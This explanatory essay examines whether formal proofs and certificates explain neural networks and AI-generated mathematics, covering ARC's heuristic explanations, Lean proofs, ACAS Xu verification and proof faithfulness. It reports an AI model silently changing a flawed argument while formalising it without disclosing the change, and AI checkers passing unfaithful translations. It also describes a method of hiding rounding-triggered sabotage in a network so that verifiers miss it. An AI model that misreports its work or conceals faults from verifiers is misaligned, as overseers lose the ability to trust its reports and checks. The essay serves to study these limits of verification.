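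An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible input pairs. Saying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit and raises the chance of each TRUE from 1/2 to 3/4. The remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

We can next compare the 15 places where a NOT gate could be in the top half with the matching places in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, while at the other seven places either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start with opposite signals. If the AND and OR gates were random, this opposition would halve at each layer, leaving a correlation of −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits. But describing the pattern takes 15 bits, so the total hardly changes.

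Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which take 7 bits to specify. So the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. In a smaller circuit, the top might be "A and B" and the bottom "not A or not B", and one of these is always true. The circuit therefore has to output TRUE, so no surprise remains.

This 23-bit explanation is also a proof, and a much better one than checking 256 cases. The earlier explanations prove nothing, although each contains something true and relevant. Surprise accounting can give credit for this partial understanding, but noticing the pattern of NOT gates reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit, even though the full explanation depends on it. A program that searched for explanations by lowering the total at each step could easily miss that pattern.

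The method also handles memorised facts sensibly. If a network has memorised a list and no explanation has a lower total than the list itself, the list is the explanation. But surprise accounting is still an informal framework and, in ARC's own assessment, lacks many details.

### Explanations that no one needs to read

ARC has since chosen a more practical test. Suppose a second program judges whether a model's output is catastrophic, and engineers want to know how often it is. The simplest method is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs, but this is impractical when they are very rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need around 10^18 runs to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate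 each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC developed the matching sampling principle from this idea. It is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same computing time. The algorithm must be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure. Suppose it runs a network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time, but the explanation gives no reason for this and suggests an average of 0. The algorithm may include those 100 results in its estimate, but it may not assume that the remaining inputs also give 1. Random testing would estimate an average of 1 by extending the 100 results to all inputs.

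The summary of a talk on this research, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. That would be useful because *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field does not yet share a definition of a "mechanistic description". But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" either, and relies on its researchers' judgment.

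The results so far concern simple cases. In 2025, ARC reported a mechanistic algorithm that matches random testing at estimating the size of a region bounded by random planes. For networks with random weights, it had a sketch of a proof and an algorithm that matched random testing in experiments. For trained networks, it had made partial progress on the case of one very wide hidden layer where training adjusts only the last set of weights. In earlier experiments on small language models, a method based on heuristic explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than random testing, but no better than methods that search for inputs that cause those outputs.

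Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its programme as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he considers less than 50% likely. He estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also sees a significant probability that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

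Success would also separate explanation from human understanding. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to estimate, for example, the probability of a catastrophic output. That estimate might be more useful to engineers than any number from a worst-case proof, but they would understand the reason for it no better than they understand the network's weights.

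## How do size and unreadability limit a proof as an explanation?

ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be too big for anyone to read. Machine-checked proofs are too big to read even for networks of a few hundred units. The loss to the reader depends on why the proof is long and which part the reader needs.

### How large certificates get

Splitting on one ReLU gives a verifier two cases to refute, and splitting on another within each case gives four. A network with n ReLUs can therefore produce up to 2^n cases. Each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, so its limit is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90 cases.

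Verifiers stay far below that number because the bounds they compute first often make a split unnecessary. But Elboher and colleagues point out that the size of a Marabou certificate depends heavily on the number of splits, which can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* measures proof size by counting proof vectors, the lists of multipliers that justify each leaf and each lemma. The table shows the average number of vectors in a certificate before and after a program removes unnecessary lemmas.

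| Networks | Vectors before | Vectors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 302,021 | 52,890 | 82% |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 69% |
| Wine classification | 55,343 | 34,853 | 37% |
| Text classification | 55,067 | 10,119 | 82% |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 82% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 69% |

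Smaller certificates take less space to store and less time to check. For ACAS Xu, the average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8. But the certificates are still far too long to read. Each vector has a multiplier for every equation in the query, and the encoding uses two equations for each ReLU, so an ACAS Xu vector can have around 600 entries. Even at one minute per vector, a person would need about 880 hours to read an average minimised certificate.

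These averages also leave out the hardest queries, because they cover only queries that every version of the tool finished. Without minimisation, Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. The simplest form of minimisation prevented all these failures, but 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

The program removes a lemma for one of two reasons: either no later step uses it, or the contradiction holds without it. The paper illustrates both with a network whose output is y = f2 + 2f3, where f2 and f3 are the outputs of ReLUs. The query asks whether y can be −1 or less. It can't, because a ReLU's output is never negative. The example certificate reaches this verdict with two lemmas and the combined equation

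−f1 + b3 − 2f2 − 4f3 + 2y = 0,

where f1 is the output of an earlier unit and b3 is the input to the third. Given the bounds on each variable, the left side is at most −2, so it can't equal 0. One lemma sets an upper limit on f2, but the calculation uses only the lower limit, so the program removes this lemma. The other lowers the maximum of b3 from 1 to 0. Without it, the left side is at most −1, which still rules out 0, so the program removes this lemma too.

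Even after the method has shrunk the certificate as far as it can, the remaining vector still contains the irrelevant terms −f1 + b3. They come from the equation for the third unit's input, which has nothing to do with why y can't be negative. Without them, the vector would give −2f2 − 4f3 + 2y = 0, which expresses the real reason. The program can't make this change because it removes lemmas but doesn't alter the vectors. It also has to keep every leaf, since each case needs its own refutation, so minimisation doesn't reduce the number of cases.

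### Two very long proofs

Mathematics has larger examples. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be given one of two colours so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. It rules out every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 but doesn't give a general reason why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number.

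The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026, is long for a different reason. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, but it relied on centuries of published work and skipped steps that experts would find obvious. Every step must be written out in Lean, and its main library, Mathlib, contained only a small part of the mathematics that Wiles used. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had to build the rest, which took 11 days and 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Excluding automatically generated boilerplate, Anthropic counts about 10.5 million lines.

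Nobody could read either proof in full. But the Fermat proof consists of about 29,500 theorems that build on each other, so a reader can learn a lot from a small selection of them. The colouring proof, like a neural network certificate, consists mostly of eliminated cases, and a selection of those would teach the reader very little.

### Does complexity set a limit on proof?

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. In Hasan's paper, x records one input to an AI system, the system's output and the policy the output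 should obey.

The theorem concerns any fixed proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. For every sufficiently large n, such a system can't prove any statement of the form "x obeys the policy and K(x) is greater than n". If it could, a program could go through the proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and print its x. The program would contain only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log n digits. A program much shorter than n would therefore print x, which contradicts K(x) being greater than n.

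Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the policy-compliant cases above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. The system can't prove both that a case complies and that its complexity exceeds the threshold, because it can't prove the claim about complexity, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. The claim about compliance may still be easy to prove. Suppose the policy is that the output never exceeds 1, and x records an input of a million random digits and an output of 0.5. The complexity K(x) is enormous, yet the proof of compliance is that 0.5 is less than 1. Hasan's recommendation to attach a separate proof to each output also depends on such proofs being available.

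The theorem implies nothing about whether people can read a proof. A simpler point about complexity is that a complete proof about a particular network can't be much shorter than the network's shortest description, because anyone who has the proof can recover the network from it. But a reader can follow an argument about a network without reading all its weights, just as they can follow the argument about the braking car without knowing how its brakes work.

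### Reading the statement

A person might read the statement of a machine-checked proof, its main lemmas or the full proof. They have to read at least the statement, because it is the claim that Lean has checked. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London shows that the statement is harder to read than it looks.

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, so anyone who tried would discover the error.

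A mistake in a formal statement is more dangerous when it makes the statement easier to prove, because the proof then succeeds. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a feature of Lean that can cause this: the function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Suppose a specification requires the first control cycle in which an alarm sounds to come before cycle 10. If the alarm never sounds, the set of cycles in which it sounds is empty, so Lean returns 0 and someone could prove that the system meets the specification.

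A short statement can also depend on very long definitions. One of Buzzard's examples is a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines, and about 5,600 of them hold the definitions that determine what the statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list.

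According to Buzzard, the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence for a theorem that claims to give a complete list, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. Safety specifications often lack this protection. If someone defines "collision" too narrowly, the theorem that no collision occurs is still true and is easier to prove.

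Sometimes the formal statement isn't the one people expect. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the file could easily have assumed that it covered the paper's main result.

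A theorem about a neural network also has to include the network. In ACAS Xu, the connections between the hidden layers alone have 12,500 weights. A program can compare these with the weights in the deployed system, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to read the conditions on the inputs and outputs and the definition of every term in those conditions.

### Starting with the main lemmas

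The main lemmas are usually the best place to learn why a theorem holds, and the Fermat proof shows how a tool can make them easy to find. Claude's agents used Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each theorem has its own entry with a plain-language description, and the platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files. A reader can start with the three large theorems that lead to the final result, then read the details of only the steps that seem doubtful or interesting. The expandable proof steps that Mitsch describes in KeYmaera X work similarly.

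Prove2Me keeps the descriptions mainly so that agents can find and reuse earlier results. The descriptions are useful to people only if they match the formal statements, and Lean can't check that.

Unlike with most safety proofs, mathematicians already understood the main lemmas of the Fermat proof, because Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The Lean proof confirmed an explanation that already existed. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the achievement.

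Nobody has such an explanation for an ACAS Xu certificate. Its lemmas only put limits on individual units. Displaying them at several levels of detail would show a reader which limits depend on which, but not an idea that connects them. A person or program would first have to find a meaningful lemma, like the statement that the two-input network computes a distance.

### Shortening and simplifying

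People can also shorten a finished proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes an AI-written proof about the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. It first had about 500,000 lines, and later pruning reduced it to about 200,000. Hales's own formal proof about packing spheres in three dimensions also has about 500,000 lines and took around 20 years of human work.

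Pruning removes code that a proof doesn't need, but a shorter proof isn't necessarily more informative, as the two proofs for the two-input network showed. An AI system may also simplify a proof by replacing its argument, and the new argument can explain something different.

This happened when Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a short proof about symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that stay the same when the rows and columns are swapped. The theorem is that if A is symmetric, the diagonal entries of A² never have a negative sum. The original proof changes coordinates so that only A's eigenvalues remain, which are the factors by which A stretches certain directions. The sum is then the total of the squared eigenvalues, which can't be negative. The researchers asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a simpler one that never changes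 coordinates. In the simpler argument, the sum is found by multiplying each entry of A by its mirror image and adding the products. The two entries are equal in a symmetric matrix, so every product is a square.

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the original proof gives 9 + 1 = 10. The simpler proof adds the squares of the four entries, 1 + 4 + 4 + 1, and also gets 10. It makes the role of symmetry clear. In the non-symmetric matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the mirror-image entries multiply to −1, and the sum is −2. But the simpler proof leaves out eigenvalues, which engineers use to tell whether a control system is stable, so for them the simplification might have removed the most useful part.

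### Translating certificates into English

The most direct remedy is to have a program explain the certificate in ordinary language. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes such a system, built at the bank J.P. Morgan. The certificates it explains concern financial compliance procedures with 207 named states, such as "SanctionsScreening". A certificate might list the steps from one state to another, or give an invariant, which here is a set of states that the procedure never leaves.

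The system relies on a simple test of faithfulness. If an explanation is faithful, it should be possible to reconstruct the certificate from the explanation alone. The test has three steps:

1. A neural network writes an explanation of the certificate. It can copy the names of states directly, which prevents most invented names.
2. Another network, which receives only the explanation, tries to reconstruct the certificate.
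3. An ordinary program compares the facts in the reconstruction with those in the original.

If the explanation mentions a sanctions check that isn't in the certificate, the reconstruction should contain it too, and the comparison will expose the error.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the system on 420 certificates of six kinds. An explanation passed only if its reconstruction contained no wrong facts. With the best single setting, 61.7% passed. Using 37 settings raised the pass rate to 90.0%. For each of the simpler types of certificate, the researchers picked the best setting. For the other types, the system tried all 37 and kept the explanation whose reconstruction preserved the most facts from the original. General-purpose language models reached only 76.1% with the best of 16 pairings, but they didn't get 37 attempts, and newer models have since overtaken them.

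Of the 42 explanations that failed, 20 assigned a state to the wrong part of the argument, 14 left out states and so caused errors in the reconstruction, and 8 misdescribed the structure, for example by presenting a repeating cycle as a one-off sequence. In 33 of the 42, the reconstruction had only one wrong fact. The researchers call most of these near misses, but one wrong fact can mislead an auditor if it concerns the step that matters.

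The reconstructing network introduced errors in 3.6% of cases even when it received correct reference explanations, so some explanations that failed the test may be good. To check whether the two networks had developed a private code that people couldn't understand, the researchers shuffled the words of the explanations. The pass rate for the single setting fell from 61.7% to 6.2%, which suggests that the reconstruction depends on what the sentences say.

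An explanation can pass even if it leaves something out, which is reasonable for a long sequence of steps. But an invariant with some of its states missing may no longer be an invariant. The training explanations came from only 48 templates, and the pass rate fell to 82.4% on templates the system hadn't seen. The people who run the procedures said the explanations were easy to understand, but the researchers haven't done a formal study with readers.

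The method also works only for small certificates. Accuracy declines when a certificate has more than about 15 states in three or more sequences, but an average ACAS Xu certificate has tens of thousands of vectors even after minimisation. A larger model might handle longer certificates, but a faithful translation can't contain a reason that the certificate lacks. If a certificate proves that a car is safe by checking 2,000 speed bands, a complete and faithful translation would list all of them in English.

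### When the prose and the formal proof differ

Mathematicians usually start with a prose explanation and have an AI system translate it into Lean. People read the prose, while Lean checks the translation. Bastounis and colleagues show that the prose and the translation can contain different arguments.

In their simplest example, the theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who heard that Lean had verified the proof might trust the faulty version.

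They found subtler differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper limits how rapidly the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the equation's input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker. In another step, which limits an effect of pressure, the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different bound. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the velocity, while Lean's also depends on how steeply the velocity changes from place to place.

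These mismatches don't make the formal theorem false, because Lean checked the formal proof's own chain of lemmas, and the bounds in that chain were strong enough to reach the conclusion. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's check provides no evidence for the argument in OpenAI's paper, which needs the same expert scrutiny as any other. They don't claim that the paper contains an error.

Some mismatches matter more than others to someone who wants an explanation. The m + 4 and m + 5 versions both sum an infinite series and differ mainly in how quickly its terms shrink, so a reader of the paper would still get the right idea. The pressure bounds rest on different reasoning, so the reader wouldn't learn how the verified proof works, and in the case of the polynomial the reader would learn something false.

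The Lean code and the prose can differ because the AI system keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the prose. If the prose contains a mistake, the system can get its code accepted only by departing from the prose. Translating the finished Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, since somebody then has to check the new translation. Rodriguez and colleagues could automate that check because their certificates, unlike mathematical prose, contain a limited set of facts that a program can list.

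Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A computer cannot always decide even whether a definition refers to anything. This result concerns all possible texts, but a person can still check a particular translation. As a more practical approach, *FaithSieve* (2026) evaluates a prose proof step by step and requires each Lean statement to match the step it represents.

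AI systems are not yet reliable judges of such matches. In 2026, Meta announced that it had translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, which Hales lists among the year's milestones. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements for one book were complete, but a user who looked through them couldn't find one without a fatal error.

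### Is checking enough?

One reply to these difficulties is that nobody has to read a proof if a program can check it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a Stanford essay on overseeing AI systems, proposes that people check the short, readable end of an argument while a formal system checks the long, mechanical end. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, goes further, arguing that proof assistants don't need to store proofs at all. In a design about fifty years old, only a small, protected part of the program can create theorems. Every theorem must therefore have followed from the rules, so the program can discard the steps, which would leave no proof for anyone to read.

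This arrangement depends on the checker being right. Paulson describes how, in July 2026, a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of numbers, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A separate checker, nanoda, also accepted it. Lean's developers have since strengthened the system. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. That checker can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so checking a proof a second time takes little time.

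The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians normally convince themselves of a claim by trying to refute it. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can cross at no more than two. Lean automates this sceptical testing, so someone who accepts its result misses the experience that would have produced understanding.

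An appeal to authority can still be a good reason for belief. People rely on thermometers and scales they haven't tested, and a proof checker can be inspected much more closely than most experts can. If a regulator only needs to know whether a theorem is true, it is largely correct to reply that the proof need only be checked, provided that somebody has read the theorem's statement. That reply is inadequate if the regulator also wants to know why the theorem is true. *Epistemic Value of Proof* similarly argues that formal correctness isn't what makes an informal proof valuable. Anthropic, which has good reason to promote its Fermat proof, also says that a formal proof shouldn't replace an account that people can understand.

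The readable account may come much later than the formal proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean proofs as a time stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way.

Engineers have another reason to want that account. Someone who tries to imagine how the braking car could hit the obstacle will soon think of a wet road, and then notice that the proof assumes a constant braking rate B.

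## Does a proof about an abstract model explain the real system?

The proof about the braking car assumes that the car's speed always falls at the rate B. On a wet road, the real car slows down less quickly, so the proof is still valid but no longer describes that car. Every safety proof relies on a match between its abstract model and a physical system, and people were arguing about whether a proof can establish that match long before anyone verified a neural network.

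### Can anyone prove a running program correct?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that talk of proving programs correct confuses algorithms with programs running on computers. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. But a running program is a physical cause, and people can learn what physical causes do only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

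In the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and objected that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that conclusive proofs don't apply to physical systems and that only inconclusive methods do. Colburn extends this point to testing in *Program verification, defeasible reasoning, and two views of computer science*, arguing that new evidence can overturn any demonstration that a running program is correct. If he is right, Fetzer's argument gives no reason to prefer tests to proofs.

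Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can prove anything about a physical program. Anyone can prove that a real program meets a specification that is always true, such as "the car either hits the obstacle or doesn't". This refutes the claim, but only by using a specification that rules nothing out.

The logician Jon Barwise took a middle position in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He compared program proofs with the rest of applied mathematics, where a theorem about a model is true of the world to the extent that the model fits. Fetzer had mainly criticized Tony Hoare's claim that one can in principle deduce from a program's text what will happen when it runs "in any given environment". Barwise noted that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Hoare's claim is defensible only in the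 second sense. Barwise also thought that models of computers fit unusually well, because people design computers and know how they work, but that models of users and surroundings fit much worse.

Barwise reports that John Dobson and Brian Randell accused Fetzer of confusing the reasons why a program works with the reasons for believing that it works. They held that a correctness proof supplies only the second kind. This is right about a table of multipliers but too strong for the braking car, where the invariant is the reason the modelled car stops in time. If the model fits the real car, the real car stops in time for the same reason.

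### Where the match can fail

The proof applies to the real car only if several assumptions hold, and each can fail independently. The table uses the car from earlier sections, travelling at 20 m/s with B = 5 m/s².

| Link | Assumption | How it can break | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | x ≤ m means no collision | x marks the middle of the car | The bonnet can hit the obstacle while x ≤ m remains true |
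| Abstract model | Braking starts at once | The brakes take 0.2 s to respond | The car travels 4 m further |
| Code | The controller decides every 0.5 s | One cycle takes 0.7 s while the car accelerates | The car needs 60.3 m instead of 54.35 m |
| Hardware | Memory keeps what the program stores | One flipped bit turns a speed of 20 (binary 10100) into 4 (00100) | The controller allows 1.6 m for stopping instead of 40 m |
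| Surroundings | The obstacle stays still | A parked lorry rolls towards the car | The gap closes faster than the car's speed implies |

The proof stays valid in every row. If a car satisfied the invariant when it began to brake and still hit the obstacle, some assumption must have been false. An investigator can therefore use the proof to narrow the search, but not to identify which assumption was false.

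Engineers therefore keep testing systems that they have verified. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) reports that the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test, among other things, timing, code assumed correct in the proof, and whether the kernel's interface does what people wanted. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether.

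### Two kinds of proof about one aircraft system

ACAS Xu, the source of many of the certificates in earlier sections, shows how much depends on what the model covers. The system advises a drone how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers computed a very large table of advice, then trained 45 neural networks to approximate it in about a thousandth of the space. Once a second, one of the networks outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

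Most proofs about ACAS Xu concern a single output of a single network. One standard property requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of inputs. In 125 of them the network never gives wrong advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain specified wrong advice. These proofs don't show that the aircraft stay apart, because a turn can come too late or later advice can reverse it. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a safety guarantee has to include how the aircraft move. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that nobody had such a proof for the networks.

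Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to produce a safety proof. Their abstract model contains two aircraft and generously assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows all advice exactly and immediately. A near miss occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude.

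They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks receive only a limited number of inputs. They then started from every possible near miss and worked backwards one second at a time, running the networks at each step to find which earlier states would have produced the advice that led there. If such a path reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 10 nautical miles apart, the system can steer the drone from a safe start into a near miss.

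The search usually found such a path in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the near misses still happened. In one, the drone turns as soon as the intruder comes into range but flies too slowly to get clear. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the drone is already moving out of the way when the network turns it back into the intruder's path.

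Random testing would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and saw an average of 17 near misses per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but 0.07 when the vertical separation was changing.

Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But the proof covers the system with rounded inputs, not the original, and it checks for near misses only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

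The proof about intruders directly ahead doesn't help an investigator explain the near miss in which the intruder came from behind, because the property doesn't apply there. The path through the two-aircraft model is much more useful. It shows that the advice caused the near miss, because the drone would have kept moving away without the turn. But it doesn't explain why the network advised that turn, which would take a mechanistic explanation.

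In another path, the network's advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near miss, just as the intruder's relative angle jumps from −180° to 180°. Both angles mean the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers. Bak and Tran call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. An engineer could test this by retraining the network on inputs that don't jump.

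The successful proof explains less than the failures do. Bak and Tran had guessed that a fast drone could avoid the problems they kept finding with slow ones. The 3.7 million cases show that fast drones stay safe in the model, but not that they stay safe because they avoid those problems.

A proof can be more informative if it starts with a rule for safe advice. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses an existing proof about a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. That proof establishes which advice is safe in which situations, and a verifier then checks the network against it. In one unsafe case, the network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then a descent at the same rate. An engineer learns from this case both what happened and which rule the network broke.

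### When the computer adds in a different order

A proof about a network's weights usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format can't represent 2^53 + 1. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. Graphics cards add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

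Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to change the answers of networks that a verifier had certified as robust. They dimmed a test image until the verifier barely certified it, then had the verifier find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the answer. Finally, they changed the pixel values at random by up to 0.0000002. They tried 32 images on each of two networks, with five standard programs for the network's main calculation. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted alteration that changed the network's answer, which the verifier had ruled out. With the program that had the largest rounding errors, they found one in 32 of 64 cases.

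These failures depended on specially dimmed images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for unaltered test images too. Jia and Rinard warn against trying to fix this by proving a slightly stronger property than necessary, because nobody has shown how large the margin would have to be.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can make the difference arbitrarily large. They gave a digit-recognition network an extra unit that computes a sum like the one above. The unit's output depends on the precision or order of the additions, and it determines whether the rest of the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. On one graphics card set-up, a sabotaged network was right 98.11% of the time when it processed ten images at once, and 0.11% of the time when it processed them one at a time.

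They then ran ten verifier set-ups on five sabotaged networks, including one from earlier work. Every set-up missed the sabotage in at least two networks. None of the eight computing environments they tried triggered the sabotage that was hardest to detect, although some order of addition would. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. A verifier can cover the real outputs if it follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network, but many machines don't add in a fixed order.

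The risk is smaller for someone who trains a network honestly, because ordinary rounding matters mainly when two answers have almost equal scores. The result is a bigger problem for proof-carrying code, which is meant to let people use a program without trusting its supplier. A supplier who knows the recipient's hardware can provide a network that has a valid proof and a hidden fault.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

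A proof can also succeed because the model leaves out the danger. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, give an example that closely resembles the braking car. Their controller checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle within the next cycle, and ignores the distance the car needs to stop. KeYmaera X nevertheless accepts a proof that the car never hits anything.

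Suppose the car is at rest, 1 m from the obstacle, and each cycle lasts 1 s. The ordinary driving software requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². Even at the maximum of 2 m/s², the car would travel only 1 m in one cycle, so the controller allows it. After one second the car is moving at 1.8 m/s with 0.1 m left, but braking at 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 m to stop.

The proof still holds because of an assumption that looks reasonable. No controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car, so the model permits only obstacles at least a stopping distance away. But the model sets the obstacle's position again in every cycle. When the car gets too close, the model has to place the obstacle further away, so the obstacle in effect moves out of the car's path.

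Selvaraj and colleagues prove a condition that detects this error. In every state the invariant permits, the obstacle must also be allowed to stay where it is. The faulty proof uses the invariant x ≤ m, which merely restates the safety rule and fails this condition. The invariant v² ≤ 2B(m − x) meets the condition and explains why a safe car stops in time. With this invariant, the proof fails for the faulty controller but succeeds for a corrected one that accounts for stopping distance.

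In another of their models, the ordinary driving software already behaves so cautiously that the safety controller never has to act. The controller is faulty, but the proof still succeeds because it does not depend on what the controller does. One can detect this by deleting the controller and checking whether the proof still works, much as coverage analysis disables one component at a time. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no behaviour is possible and every safety rule holds vacuously. Checking that the model allows at least one run catches this contradiction, but it does not detect a controller that never acts.

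### World models and the AI inside them

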